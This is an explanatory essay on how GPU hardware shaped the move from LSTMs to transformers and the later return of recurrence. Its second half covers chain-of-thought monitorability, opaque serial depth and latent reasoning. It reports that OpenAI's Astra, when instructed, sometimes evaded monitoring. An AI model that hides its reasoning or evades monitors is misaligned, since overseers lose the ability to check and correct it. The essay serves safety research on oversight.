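Recurrent networks led language modelling until the transformer appeared in 2017. Transformers suited GPUs much better, which makes this a more plausible case of a hardware lottery than the decline of expert systems. The evidence is also better, because researchers have compared the two designs using the same number of operations and have redesigned recurrent networks to run well on GPUs.

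### Why one fills a GPU and the other doesn't

A recurrent network reads text in order and keeps a state, a fixed-length list of numbers that carries what it has read so far. At each token it computes

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t)

where x_t stands for the current token, h_(t−1) is the state after the previous token, and f is the same function every time. The best-known version is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. It has gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to write. The network calculates each gate from the current token and its own previous state, so it can't set the gates for token 500 until it has finished with token 499.

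A transformer has no such chain in training. The whole passage is already known, so each layer works on every position at once. A mask in the attention step hides later tokens so that the model can't see the token it is supposed to predict. The layers still run in order, but a 32-layer model runs 32 of them whether the passage has a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand.

Suppose an H100 trains a model on 32 passages of 2,048 tokens each. With a transformer, the chip can multiply each weight matrix by all 65,536 tokens together, far more than the 295 or so it needs for full speed. With an LSTM, it can do the same for the weights that act on the tokens. But it can multiply the weights that act on the LSTM's state by only 32 inputs at a time, one from each passage, and it has to repeat that step 2,048 times. If it fetches the weights from main memory every time, the roofline rule limits the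 step to about 11 percent of peak speed. Training on more passages at once raises that percentage but doesn't reduce the number of steps.

*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), a project at Apple, gives an idea of how much speed recurrent networks lose by processing tokens one by one. Its method for running them in parallel was up to 665 times as fast. The one-by-one version was a simple program, so careful engineering would have closed some of that gap.

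### Learning per operation

Comparing networks at equal operation counts can show whether a slow one still learns well from each operation. A multiplication counts once no matter how long the chip takes to do it, so using the chip poorly lengthens training but doesn't worsen the score.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, made this comparison for LSTMs and transformers. They trained LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million, all on the same kind of web text. One set of transformers used current components. Another, the "retro" set, went back to the components of early transformers. For each design they recorded the lowest loss (the average error in predicting the next token) at each amount of computation, and fitted the curve

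loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the number of operations, and 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A larger exponent α means the removable loss falls faster as computation grows. The last column, calculated from the exponents, shows how much more computation each design needs to halve the part of its loss above 1.9.

| Design | Exponent α | Computation needed to halve the removable loss |
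|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000 times as much |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | about 2,400 times as much |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700 times as much |

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as many to reach 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

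Gundlach and colleagues then used the curves to explain a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group could account for a factor of 3,360 at a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers supplied a factor of 352. Because these gains multiply, the group measured shares on a logarithmic scale, where 352 makes up 72 percent of 3,360. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed another factor of 3.7, bringing the combined share to 88 percent.

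The factor of 352 is much less certain than the factor of 29, because the 2023 budget is more than 10,000 times the size of any run in the study and small errors in the exponents grow when extrapolated that far. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25 percent either way, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer's advantage at small scale is solid, and it probably grows with scale, but nobody trained a large LSTM to check.

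### What an equal count leaves in

Comparing the models at an equal count doesn't correct for the years of tuning that went into the transformer, the design that suited the chip. The retro transformer is a partial check on this, because it lacks several improvements made after 2017 but has almost the same scaling exponent as the modern one. If such improvements had produced the transformer's lead, the retro version should have scaled much more like the LSTM.

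Some of the effort accumulated on transformers is harder to remove from the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues searched for good learning rates separately for each design. They also improved on older LSTM practice by turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, and this change alone cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. But they found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, while researchers had spent years on the same problem for transformers. They concede that better settings could shrink the gap or even change the slope. Similarly, researchers long thought that SGD, a simple training procedure, was much worse for transformers than the usual one, Adam, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

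The LSTM in the study was also old-fashioned. It had a single layer at every size, while the transformers gained layers as they grew, and its training signal reached back only 32 tokens in passages of 128. One layer was a fair choice for that setup, since adding a second made the LSTM worse. Still, the result applies to LSTMs as people knew how to build them before the transformer, not to recurrent networks in general.

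### Running a recurrence in parallel

Recurrence came back once researchers gave up the part of it that forced chips to wait. Take a state that changes by the rule

h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + b_t

and suppose that a_t and b_t depend only on the current token. The network can then calculate all of them in advance. Two steps in a row give

h_2 = a_2 (a_1 h_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (a_2 a_1) h_0 + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)

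Two steps in a row have the same form as a single step, with a_2 a_1 in place of a and a_2 b_1 + b_2 in place of b. For instance, "halve the state and add 4" followed by "halve it and add 2" is the same as "quarter it and add 4". The chip can merge the two steps without the starting state.

It can therefore merge tokens 1 and 2 while it merges tokens 3 and 4, then merge those results with each other, and so on. This procedure, called a parallel scan, computes the state at every position in about log₂ L rounds for L tokens, or about 13 for 8,192 tokens. An LSTM can't be computed this way because it passes its previous state through nonlinear functions, so two of its steps don't merge into one step of the same kind.

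Scans were already in the computing literature in 1986. Mamba, a design from 2023, used one to train a state-space model, a family of networks built on linear recurrences that came out of control theory. A scan solves the waiting problem but still leaves tensor cores with little to do, since most of its work consists of multiplying and adding individual numbers. Mamba-2, from 2024, dealt with that as well. Written out in full, the recurrence is

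h_t = b_t + a_t b_(t−1) + a_t a_(t−1) b_(t−2) + …

so the state at each position is a weighted sum of everything that came before. A program can put those weights into a table, with a row for each output and a column for each input, and use matrix multiplication to build and apply it. It does this for short stretches of text and carries the state from one stretch to the next, because a table for the whole text would grow with the square of its length. The calculation looks much like attention without the exponentials, and for that reason many designs in this family go by the name of linear attention.

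Mamba-2 shrinks all the numbers in a block of state by the same factor at each step, so that the table takes little compute to build. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this change made training faster and simpler but gave up some expressive power, and that Mamba-2 did worse than the original Mamba when both had the same inference budget. Albert Gu and Tri Dao, two of the original Mamba's designers, co-wrote the paper. This is a direct example of a chip shaping a design, since Mamba-2 replaced a more capable version with one that tensor cores could run.

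Mamba-3 repairs some of the damage and also addresses the speed of text generation. When this type of model generates text, the chip loads the state, does very little arithmetic on it and stores it back, so most of the hardware sits idle. Lahoti and colleagues replaced that small update with a matrix multiplication. The new version does up to four times as many operations per token in about the same time, and the extra operations improve the results. At 1.5 billion weights, its average score on language tests was 2.2 percentage points above a transformer's and 1.9 above Mamba-2's.

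### Bringing back the LSTM

Danieli and colleagues went further and ran networks with nonlinear state updates in parallel, by applying Newton's method to all the tokens together. The method starts with a guess for the state at every token and, near each guess, replaces the update function with a linear approximation. This turns the whole passage into a linear recurrence, which a scan can solve to get better guesses, and the procedure repeats. In the worst case it needs as many rounds as there are tokens, which would make it useless, but three rounds were enough for the networks in the study.

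They also had to simplify the LSTM. In the classic version, every number in the state can affect every other number at the next step, so merging two steps would mean multiplying two large matrices. In the simplified version, each number affects only itself at the next step, and other layers mix the numbers. They trained this LSTM, a similarly simplified GRU (a smaller variant of the LSTM), Mamba-2 and a transformer, all with about 7 billion weights. The last column below comes from a separate test in which single-layer networks had to classify strings of bits by whether they contained an odd number of ones.

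| Design | Perplexity at about 7 billion weights | Accuracy on odd or even |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 8.62 | 51% |
| Simplified LSTM | 9.16 | 100% |
| Simplified GRU | 9.19 | 100% |
| Transformer | 9.55 | 53% |

The LSTM's result is hard to reconcile with the curves from Gundlach and colleagues, which would imply a roughly 300-fold gap in the transformer's favour at this scale. The most likely explanation is that the two groups tested very different models, both called LSTMs. The LSTM in *ParaRNN* is a modern deep transformer with a recurrent layer in place of attention, and most of its weights are in dense layers that both designs share. Much of the old LSTM's handicap seems to have come from the architecture around the recurrence rather than the recurrence itself.

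The comparison somewhat favours the recurrent models, because Danieli and colleagues gave them two components from Mamba that the transformer didn't have. None of the four models learned very much, either. They all scored between 23 and 27 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, which is about what guessing would give. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), a guide to this kind of method, says that faster training can't improve a network that is poor to begin with, and that recurrent designs still struggle against transformers.

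*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison at equal operation counts. The xLSTM is a successor to the LSTM, and the version tested here uses only cells that a chip can train in parallel. The study covers 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion weights and budgets of up to 8.5 × 10²² operations. The largest budget exceeds the 2023 budget that Gundlach's group could reach only by extrapolating its curves. The xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer for the same number of operations across the whole range.

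The xLSTM's advantage seems to come from needing less computation to process a text. Attention compares every pair of tokens, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length, while a recurrence's grows in proportion to the length. An xLSTM can therefore have more weights for the same compute budget. When Beck and colleagues plotted loss against size for the best model at each budget, both designs fell close to the same line, so the xLSTM did better mostly because it had more weights.

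There are two reasons to discount this result a little. Three of the study's five authors, including Hochreiter, work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM. The study's transformer also follows Llama 2, a 2023 design with full attention in every layer, while many newer transformers avoid much of that computation by having most layers attend to only part of the text. Even so, the study is strong evidence against the idea that recurrent networks inherently learn less per operation.

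### What recurrent networks forget

A recurrent network can have a lower average loss than a transformer and still be worse at copying a passage or finding a name that appeared thousands of tokens ago. It has to fit everything it has read into a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and can go back to any of them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that linear layers do well on stored knowledge and very short contexts, but that models need attention to recall things from more than a few hundred tokens back. Linear layers learn this kind of recall so much more slowly that longer training is unlikely to fix it. A faster chip would not remove this problem, although a larger state would ease it.

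Most developers who want recurrence therefore use hybrids, which keep attention in some layers. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest test of these at a useful size. It starts from Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion weights, in which three quarters of the layers can attend only to a limited window of recent text. It replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear recurrence, and keeps nearly everything else the same.

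The hybrid trained at least as fast per token as the original. It needed 35 percent fewer tokens to reach the same loss on web text and 49 percent fewer to match the original's MMLU score. On a test of finding information in texts of about 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 and the original 70.9 when both used the same method of extending their context. With another method, the hybrid scored 85.0. It did slightly worse than the original on two held-out tests, one of coding and one of mathematics. Better use of the chip can't explain the gain, since speed per token was about equal.

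Merrill and colleagues point to a difference in what transformer and recurrent layers can compute. Transformers are poor at tracking a state that changes many times, such as the value of a variable in a running program, because that takes a long series of dependent steps. Recurrent layers can do this, and attention can look up information from earlier in the input. They proved that a hybrid of the two can express some problems that neither can express alone.

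### Which large models use recurrence

Purely recurrent language models have stayed small. Those reviewed in *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) all have fewer than 15 billion weights. Hybrids, which combine recurrent and attention layers, have grown far larger, and most use a similar mix of layers. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), about a quarter of the layers in the median hybrid of 2026 use attention over the full text, though that figure is based on only seven models.

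The table uses layer counts from Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of models whose designs are public.

| Model, 2026 | Total weights | Linear recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | 2.8 trillion | 69 | 24 |
| Successor to Ling 3.0 Flash (October) | 560 billion | 63 | 9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (August) | 320 billion | 34 | 11 |
| Mistral's largest model in the catalogue (October) | 1 trillion | 0 | 72 |
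| Meta's largest model in the catalogue (October) | 816 billion | 0 | 62 |
| Tencent Hy4 (November) | 770 billion | 0 | 78 |
| GLM-5.4 (November) | about 750 billion | 0 | 78 |

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, was the biggest open-weight model at the time, as Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. It had the same 69 recurrent layers as its November successor. NVIDIA has built hybrids too. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) the company describes a model of 550 billion weights that mixes Mamba layers with attention. When given 8,000 tokens and asked to write 64,000, it produced text 4.8 to 5.9 times as fast as two comparable models that rely more on attention, and 1.6 times as fast as Qwen 3.5, which is also a hybrid. (NVIDIA ran its own model on its own software and the others on a different program, which may account for part of the difference.)

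The main commercial attraction of recurrent networks is their speed on long texts. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, explains that each head (one of the units that work side by side in a layer) in K3's recurrent layers keeps a single table of 128 by 128 numbers, however long the text gets. Short texts gain little. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites work in which linear attention becomes faster than ordinary attention only from about 8,000 tokens.

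Attention has been getting more efficient as well. Most of the very large models in Raschka's catalogue from the autumn of 2026 have no recurrent layers. They reduce computation by limiting a layer to a window of recent tokens or to a couple of thousand relevant ones. A 552-billion-weight model from September, without recurrent layers, stores about 3 kilobytes per token of context, compared with 27 for K3. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, used recurrent layers in its smaller model in August but not in its larger one in November. So recurrence is competitive again but not clearly ahead.

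### Did the hardware decide it?

GPUs gave the transformer a large advantage in 2017, which very likely sped up its rise. But the LSTM of the time also learned less per operation, and a different chip would not have changed that. The transformer's lead was small at small scale and grew with the compute budget. GPUs therefore helped it in two ways. They ran it efficiently, and they made computation cheap enough to train models large enough for its better scaling to matter. With scarcer hardware, the LSTM might have stayed competitive for longer, though probably not permanently.

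The years after 2017 fit the lottery claim better. The scan was decades old and GPUs could run it, so the hardware didn't prevent anyone from building a competitive linear recurrence much sooner. The obstacles were missing software and the small number of people looking for one. Hooker's account would predict both obstacles once a rival design fits the chip and attracts the field's researchers. The software may now be getting easier to write, for a reason she didn't foresee. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's model team, reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's GPU code optimisation in the later stages of the project.

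For nonlinear recurrences, the barrier to parallel computation is partly mathematical. A step that can't be computed without the previous step's result has to wait for it on any machine, and Newton's method avoids the wait only when a few iterations are enough. Danieli and colleagues say that the linear form of today's recurrent layers is "dictated by necessity rather than choice". That form limits what the layers can compute, and Mamba-2 fails the test of whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. The limit also matters for readable reasoning, since a model that can't do long serial computation internally benefits more from writing out its steps.

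Even that loss is shrinking, because Mamba-3 and the recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid can track some changing states while remaining linear. In the one comparison at 7 billion weights, the nonlinear networks predicted text worse than Mamba-2 did. The chips seem to have determined which kind of recurrence survived, but there is no sign so far that they kept a better language model from winning.

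## Readable chain of thought as a result of parallel architecture

Large language models now consist almost entirely of layers that chips can train in parallel. This design won partly because it suited GPUs, but it may also have accidentally helped safety by making models easier to oversee than their predecessors. These models can do only a limited number of steps in a row before producing a token, so they have to write down the intermediate results of a long calculation, and people can read what they write.

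### From parallel training to written reasoning

Transformers can train on every position of a text at once only because information moves up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones, never from a higher layer to a lower one. If the model works something out in layer 40, only the layers above 40 can use it, even at later tokens. In a model with 60 layers, a chain of reasoning within a single pass can be at most 60 layers long.

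Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer's parallel design limits it to solving problems in a class called TC⁰ in one pass. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems for inputs of any length, as long as each layer can contain many gates working in parallel. If some widely held conjectures in complexity theory are true, one pass can't exactly solve large systems of linear equations or large versions of the true-or-false puzzles that SAT solvers handle. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer has similar limits, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff. They label the idea speculative, and in 2022 they saw it as a possible weakness of scaling.

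The limits apply to a single pass. The model feeds each token it writes back into the first layer, and all 60 layers can then work on it. Repeating this allows a much longer calculation, but the intermediate results have to go through the text, which is a narrow channel. One token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a top layer of 5,000 16-bit numbers can hold 80,000 bits.

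Korbak, Balesni and colleagues base a safety argument on this limit in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). If a task needs enough steps in a row, a transformer has to put some of its reasoning into its chain of thought, where a person or another model can look for signs of misbehaviour. They call this monitoring imperfect and possibly fragile. Korbak said in a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), that the field "got lucky".

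Parallel training explains why long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but not why those tokens make sense to people. They do because models first learn to predict text that people wrote, and mostly keep using words with their usual meanings. A company could still train a model with the same parallel architecture to reason in invented symbols.

### Measuring opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), of Google DeepMind, made the argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat a model's whole calculation as a circuit of simple operations, each of which either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on the longest path from an input to an output. Adding up n numbers takes a depth of about log₂ n, because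 the circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on.

Next they mark the points that people can read, which in an ordinary language model are the input and output tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through any of these points, measured in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit has to be reasonably small, since otherwise a huge lookup table could replace any calculation. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so the published figures are upper bounds.

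Brown-Cohen and his colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron replaces negative results with zero.

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and replaces negatives (1 step), which makes 2.
- The second multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and replaces negatives (1), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2), which makes 3.

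The total is 9. They did the same by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens.

| Model | Depth | Depth at maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The length of the text hardly matters. In the 27B model it adds only 340 of the 11,662 steps.

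For a transformer with L layers and D numbers at each position, a layer has to add up at most T numbers in its attention step and about D numbers elsewhere. Its depth therefore grows as

O(L(log T + log D))

In a recurrent network, a path can also move sideways from one token's state to the next. It can go up at most L times and sideways at most T times, and each move takes about log D steps, so the bound is

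O((L + T) log D)

With 60 layers, 100,000 tokens and 5,000 numbers per position, and ignoring constants, the transformer can do 60 × (16.6 + 12.3), or about 1,700, steps in a row, and the recurrent network can do 100,060 × 12.3, or about 1.2 million. The recurrent network could therefore do roughly 700 times as many steps without writing anything that people could read.

It is less clear how mixture-of-experts models compare. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used a program that calculates these bounds automatically, and got 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion weights and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that mixture of experts probably reduces depth, but their mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers and read only 512 tokens. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) later used the same program on Gemma 4, and got 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts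 model with 26 billion weights but 13,750 for an ordinary one with 31 billion.

### Why linear recurrences stay shallow

The figure of 1.2 million is for nonlinear recurrent networks like the LSTM. The linear recurrences in Mamba and Kimi K3 have far lower opaque serial depth, even though they also update a state token by token when they generate text. This is because opaque serial depth depends on the shallowest circuit for a function, not on the order in which a chip runs it. A parallel scan can compute a linear recurrence over T tokens in about log₂ T rounds, so the state after 100,000 tokens is only about 17 rounds deep.

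*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) accordingly counts Mamba as only moderately deeper than a transformer. DeltaNet layers, the kind in Kimi K3, add somewhat more depth because merging two of their steps means multiplying two matrices. For 128 by 128 matrices, that takes about 8 serial steps per round of merging, or well over 100 per layer for a long text. Sheffield and colleagues, most of whom work at the safety organisation Redwood Research, find K3's extra depth "somewhat concerning", though it is far less than that of a true recurrent network.

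Hardware fit and low depth are closely linked, because if a chip can compute a layer's exact output for every token in a few parallel rounds, those rounds form a shallow circuit for the layer. Designers who insist on fast parallel training therefore get low opaque serial depth as a by-product. They can still increase depth in two ways, both of which researchers used in 2026. One is to run each text through the same layers several times. The other is to train on an approximation of a recurrence and use the real one to generate text.

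### A stricter measure

Any depth figure depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues leave this partly to judgement. They suggest checking whether people can use what appears at a given point to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or considering what training rewarded at that point.

Sheffield and colleagues published a firmer rule in November 2026, after an earlier version in September. A point in the calculation counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images. Its developers must not have added other kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens, and must not have changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some different sort of data. Anyone who knows the architecture and the training plan can apply the rule before training starts. For a standard transformer, the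 resulting depth is roughly

L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. The 60-layer example comes to 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160, this time with constants included. Doubling the width adds only 240 steps and doubling the text length adds 60, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. That is why years of growth have barely changed the depth of open models. None that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000, and developers have mostly obtained longer computations by letting models write more.

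A known flaw in the measure is that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because of a calculation that has many sequential steps but very little arithmetic. Sheffield and colleagues don't think its depth is a real concern. The rule also deliberately excludes the effects of ordinary later training, so a chain of thought that has drifted into gibberish still counts as readable, because nobody could have predicted the drift from the architecture.

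### Diffusion language models

A text diffusion model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block over several rounds. This suits a chip that serves a single user, because the chip can apply each weight it fetches to every token in the block. Revising the whole block also makes the reasoning harder to follow, since later words can influence earlier ones.

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind made from Gemma 4's 26-billion-weight model, passes two things from each round to the next. One is the current draft, which people can read. The other is a vector for each position, an average of the vectors for all possible tokens, weighted by how likely the model thinks each one is. Engels and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, calculated the depth both ways. If the vectors are unreadable, the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the original Gemma 4 model. If they are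 readable, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The higher figure assumes the maximum of 48 rounds. The model usually stops after 12 to 16.)

To find out which figure is closer to the truth, the researchers limited what the vectors could carry. When they kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only tokens with a probability above 3 percent, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. With the 3 percent cut-off, more than 85 percent of the remaining tokens were the word that ended up at that position or nearby, or a word with a similar meaning. The top-eight version kept many unrelated tokens, which may be noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that these tokens carried hidden reasoning.

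The vectors in DiffusionGemma seem to hold mostly guesses about the next draft. The model was also about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4 in tests of whether a reader can work out what influenced an answer. This may be partly because long answers take up many blocks, which the model writes in order.

Within a block, DiffusionGemma can write and revise text out of reading order. When asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told to answer before explaining, it first wrote 9. It then filled in the reasoning below and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. In another test, it had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next numbers, and only then replaced it with the word. In those cases, the finished text doesn't show the digit that the calculation relied on.

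Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as a deep model, because nothing in its early training tied the vectors to human meanings. They expect methods for reading vectors to work less well on larger models. Engels and colleagues also warn that their results depend on details of this design, and that heavy reinforcement learning could make the vectors harder to read. Their evidence is good for the model they tested. A rule meant for models that nobody has trained yet has reason to be more cautious. (Under Redwood's rule, diffusion models that pass only tokens between rounds are no deeper than ordinary ones.)

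### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some researchers want to widen the narrow channel between tokens. In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its top-layer vector back in as the next input and writes nothing until it answers. Coconut, which Meta published in 2024, is the best-known example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that depth then grows in proportion to the number of hidden steps. For the 60-layer model above, 10,000 such steps give a depth of about 17 million, compared with 1,700 when it writes in words.

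Like the LSTM, these methods are hard to train in parallel, because no training text supplies the vectors in advance. They also need a training signal, which *MUX* (2026) gets from written reasoning by training each vector to stand for a stretch of it. MUX was the best latent method in all 32 combinations tested of two training sets, four language models and four mathematics tests. This ranking covers only latent methods, so it doesn't show whether MUX beats reasoning in words.

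Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the words and send the vector as well. Their design, developed largely at Microsoft, combines the two into the next input:

next input = (W_H h) × σ(W_G e)

Here h is the top-layer vector from the previous position and e is the vector for the token the model has just generated. W_H and W_G are learned weight matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The token thus controls how much of each part of h gets through. The two extra matrix multiplications add less than 1 percent to the computation needed to generate a token. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a similar design, the Latent Recurrent Transformer, which carries a vector from a high layer to the next token.

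Using the vector adds little computation during generation because the model already writes one token at a time. Using it exactly in training would mean giving up parallelism. Wang and colleagues instead run the whole text through the model as usual, shift all the top-layer vectors one position to the right, combine them with the tokens and run the text through again. Each pass is fully parallel but takes as much computation as an ordinary one. With k passes, the model is trained on carrying information across k − 1 tokens.

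To save money, they add the extra passes only towards the end of training. In the cheaper schedule, 75 percent of training uses one pass, 22 percent uses two and 3 percent uses three. The average is 0.75 + 0.44 + 0.09, or 1.28 passes, so training takes 28 percent more computation than it would with one pass throughout. A model trained with the three-pass portion stayed stable when the loop ran for 1,000 passes. Without that portion, the model became unstable when the loop ran for longer than it had in training.

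The table gives scores for models with 1 billion weights after they had learned to follow instructions. The full-bandwidth models read each prompt twice before answering.

| Model | Pretraining compute, billions of token passes | GSM8K (maths) | MATH-500 (maths) | HumanEval (coding) | MBPP (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 400 billion tokens | 400 | 68.4 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 40.3 |
| Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens | 512 | 71.8 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 41.7 |
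| Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens | 600 | 73.1 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 42.3 |
| Standard, 1 trillion tokens | 1,000 | 70.1 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 41.9 |

On three of the four tests, the full-bandwidth model trained with 600 billion token passes beat a standard model trained with 1 trillion. Before instruction training, it also tended to reach its answers with less written reasoning, as expected if it no longer had to write everything down. This effect was weaker after training on worked examples written by ordinary models.

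The vector increases opaque serial depth, because a path that used to pass through a word at every token can now run from the first token to the last without passing through any. As Wang and colleagues point out, it doesn't increase total serial depth, because text already links each token to the next. Redwood's researchers treat scaled-up versions of this design as among the most worrying.

This small model may not use all that depth. Wang and colleagues took four mathematics answers, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to rebuild the model's internal record of each in parallel instead of token by token. After three passes, the model predicted the same next token at 99.88 percent of positions. A circuit only about three times as deep as a standard transformer therefore does nearly the same calculation. Parallel training may be the cause, since its three passes give the model practice at carrying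 information across only two tokens.

Reinforcement learning on long problems could teach a model to use much more of the loop, but it runs into the hardware problem again, because the exact method can score an answer written by a different version of the model only by replaying it one token at a time. Wang and colleagues propose some approximations but haven't tested them. At 1 billion weights, though, the hardware barrier to this kind of recurrence has shrunk to a pretraining overhead of 28 to 50 percent. That seems a weak basis for expecting reasoning to stay readable, especially if future chips run long sequential computations more efficiently.

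### The dispute over Astra

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's next model used a technique that would make it reveal less of its thinking. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the technique was recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. Such a model runs a token through the same block of layers several times before it writes the next one. Running 32 layers twice takes as many steps as running 64 layers once, but requires storing only half as many weights. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power.

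Looping also keeps training parallel, because the recurrence runs through the layers and not from token to token. So the preference for parallel training doesn't discourage looping.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

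OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the reporting was confused. He said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka was also sceptical of the report. He notes that looping doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, since ordinary layers also compute in hidden vectors between tokens. A looped model might need to write less, but a larger model might too.

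Pachocki's statement rules out the worst case, in which most of Astra's reasoning is hidden, but it still allows for a sizeable change. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's later models were no deeper or even somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI is using few loops for now and could easily add more. Nobody outside the company knows. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a blog post from the same week, guesses that Astra uses three or four loops. It also cites published work in which a model with 3.5 billion weights trained with an average of 32 loops, while the largest looped model so far, at 20 billion weights, uses two. This suggests that many loops may not be worthwhile at large scale, though nobody has published a test at the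 size of a frontier model. According to Sheffield and colleagues, depth would also grow with the length of the text, as it does in a true recurrent network, if the loops shared one store of past tokens instead of each keeping its own.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information, and when OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the model card describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. The decline also appeared in OpenAI's standard tests, according to a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI found that Astra behaved better than Sol overall, so a less revealing chain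 of thought doesn't mean that the model misbehaves more.

Outsiders can't tell how much of the decline comes from the architecture, because Astra differs from Sol in too many other ways. Sheffield and colleagues say the public evidence is consistent with extra depth being a significant factor. Pachocki had said two days earlier that monitoring was getting harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

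### Weaknesses in the depth argument

Even for a standard transformer, the argument covers only tasks that need a long series of steps. The limits that Merrill and Sabharwal proved apply to large enough inputs, and they note that a real model may solve small cases easily. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), they also proved that transformers can track a changing state and tell whether two points in a network are connected if the number of layers grows with just the logarithm of the input's length. For 100,000 tokens that logarithm is about 17, and large models have several times as many layers, though the proof's constant factors also matter.

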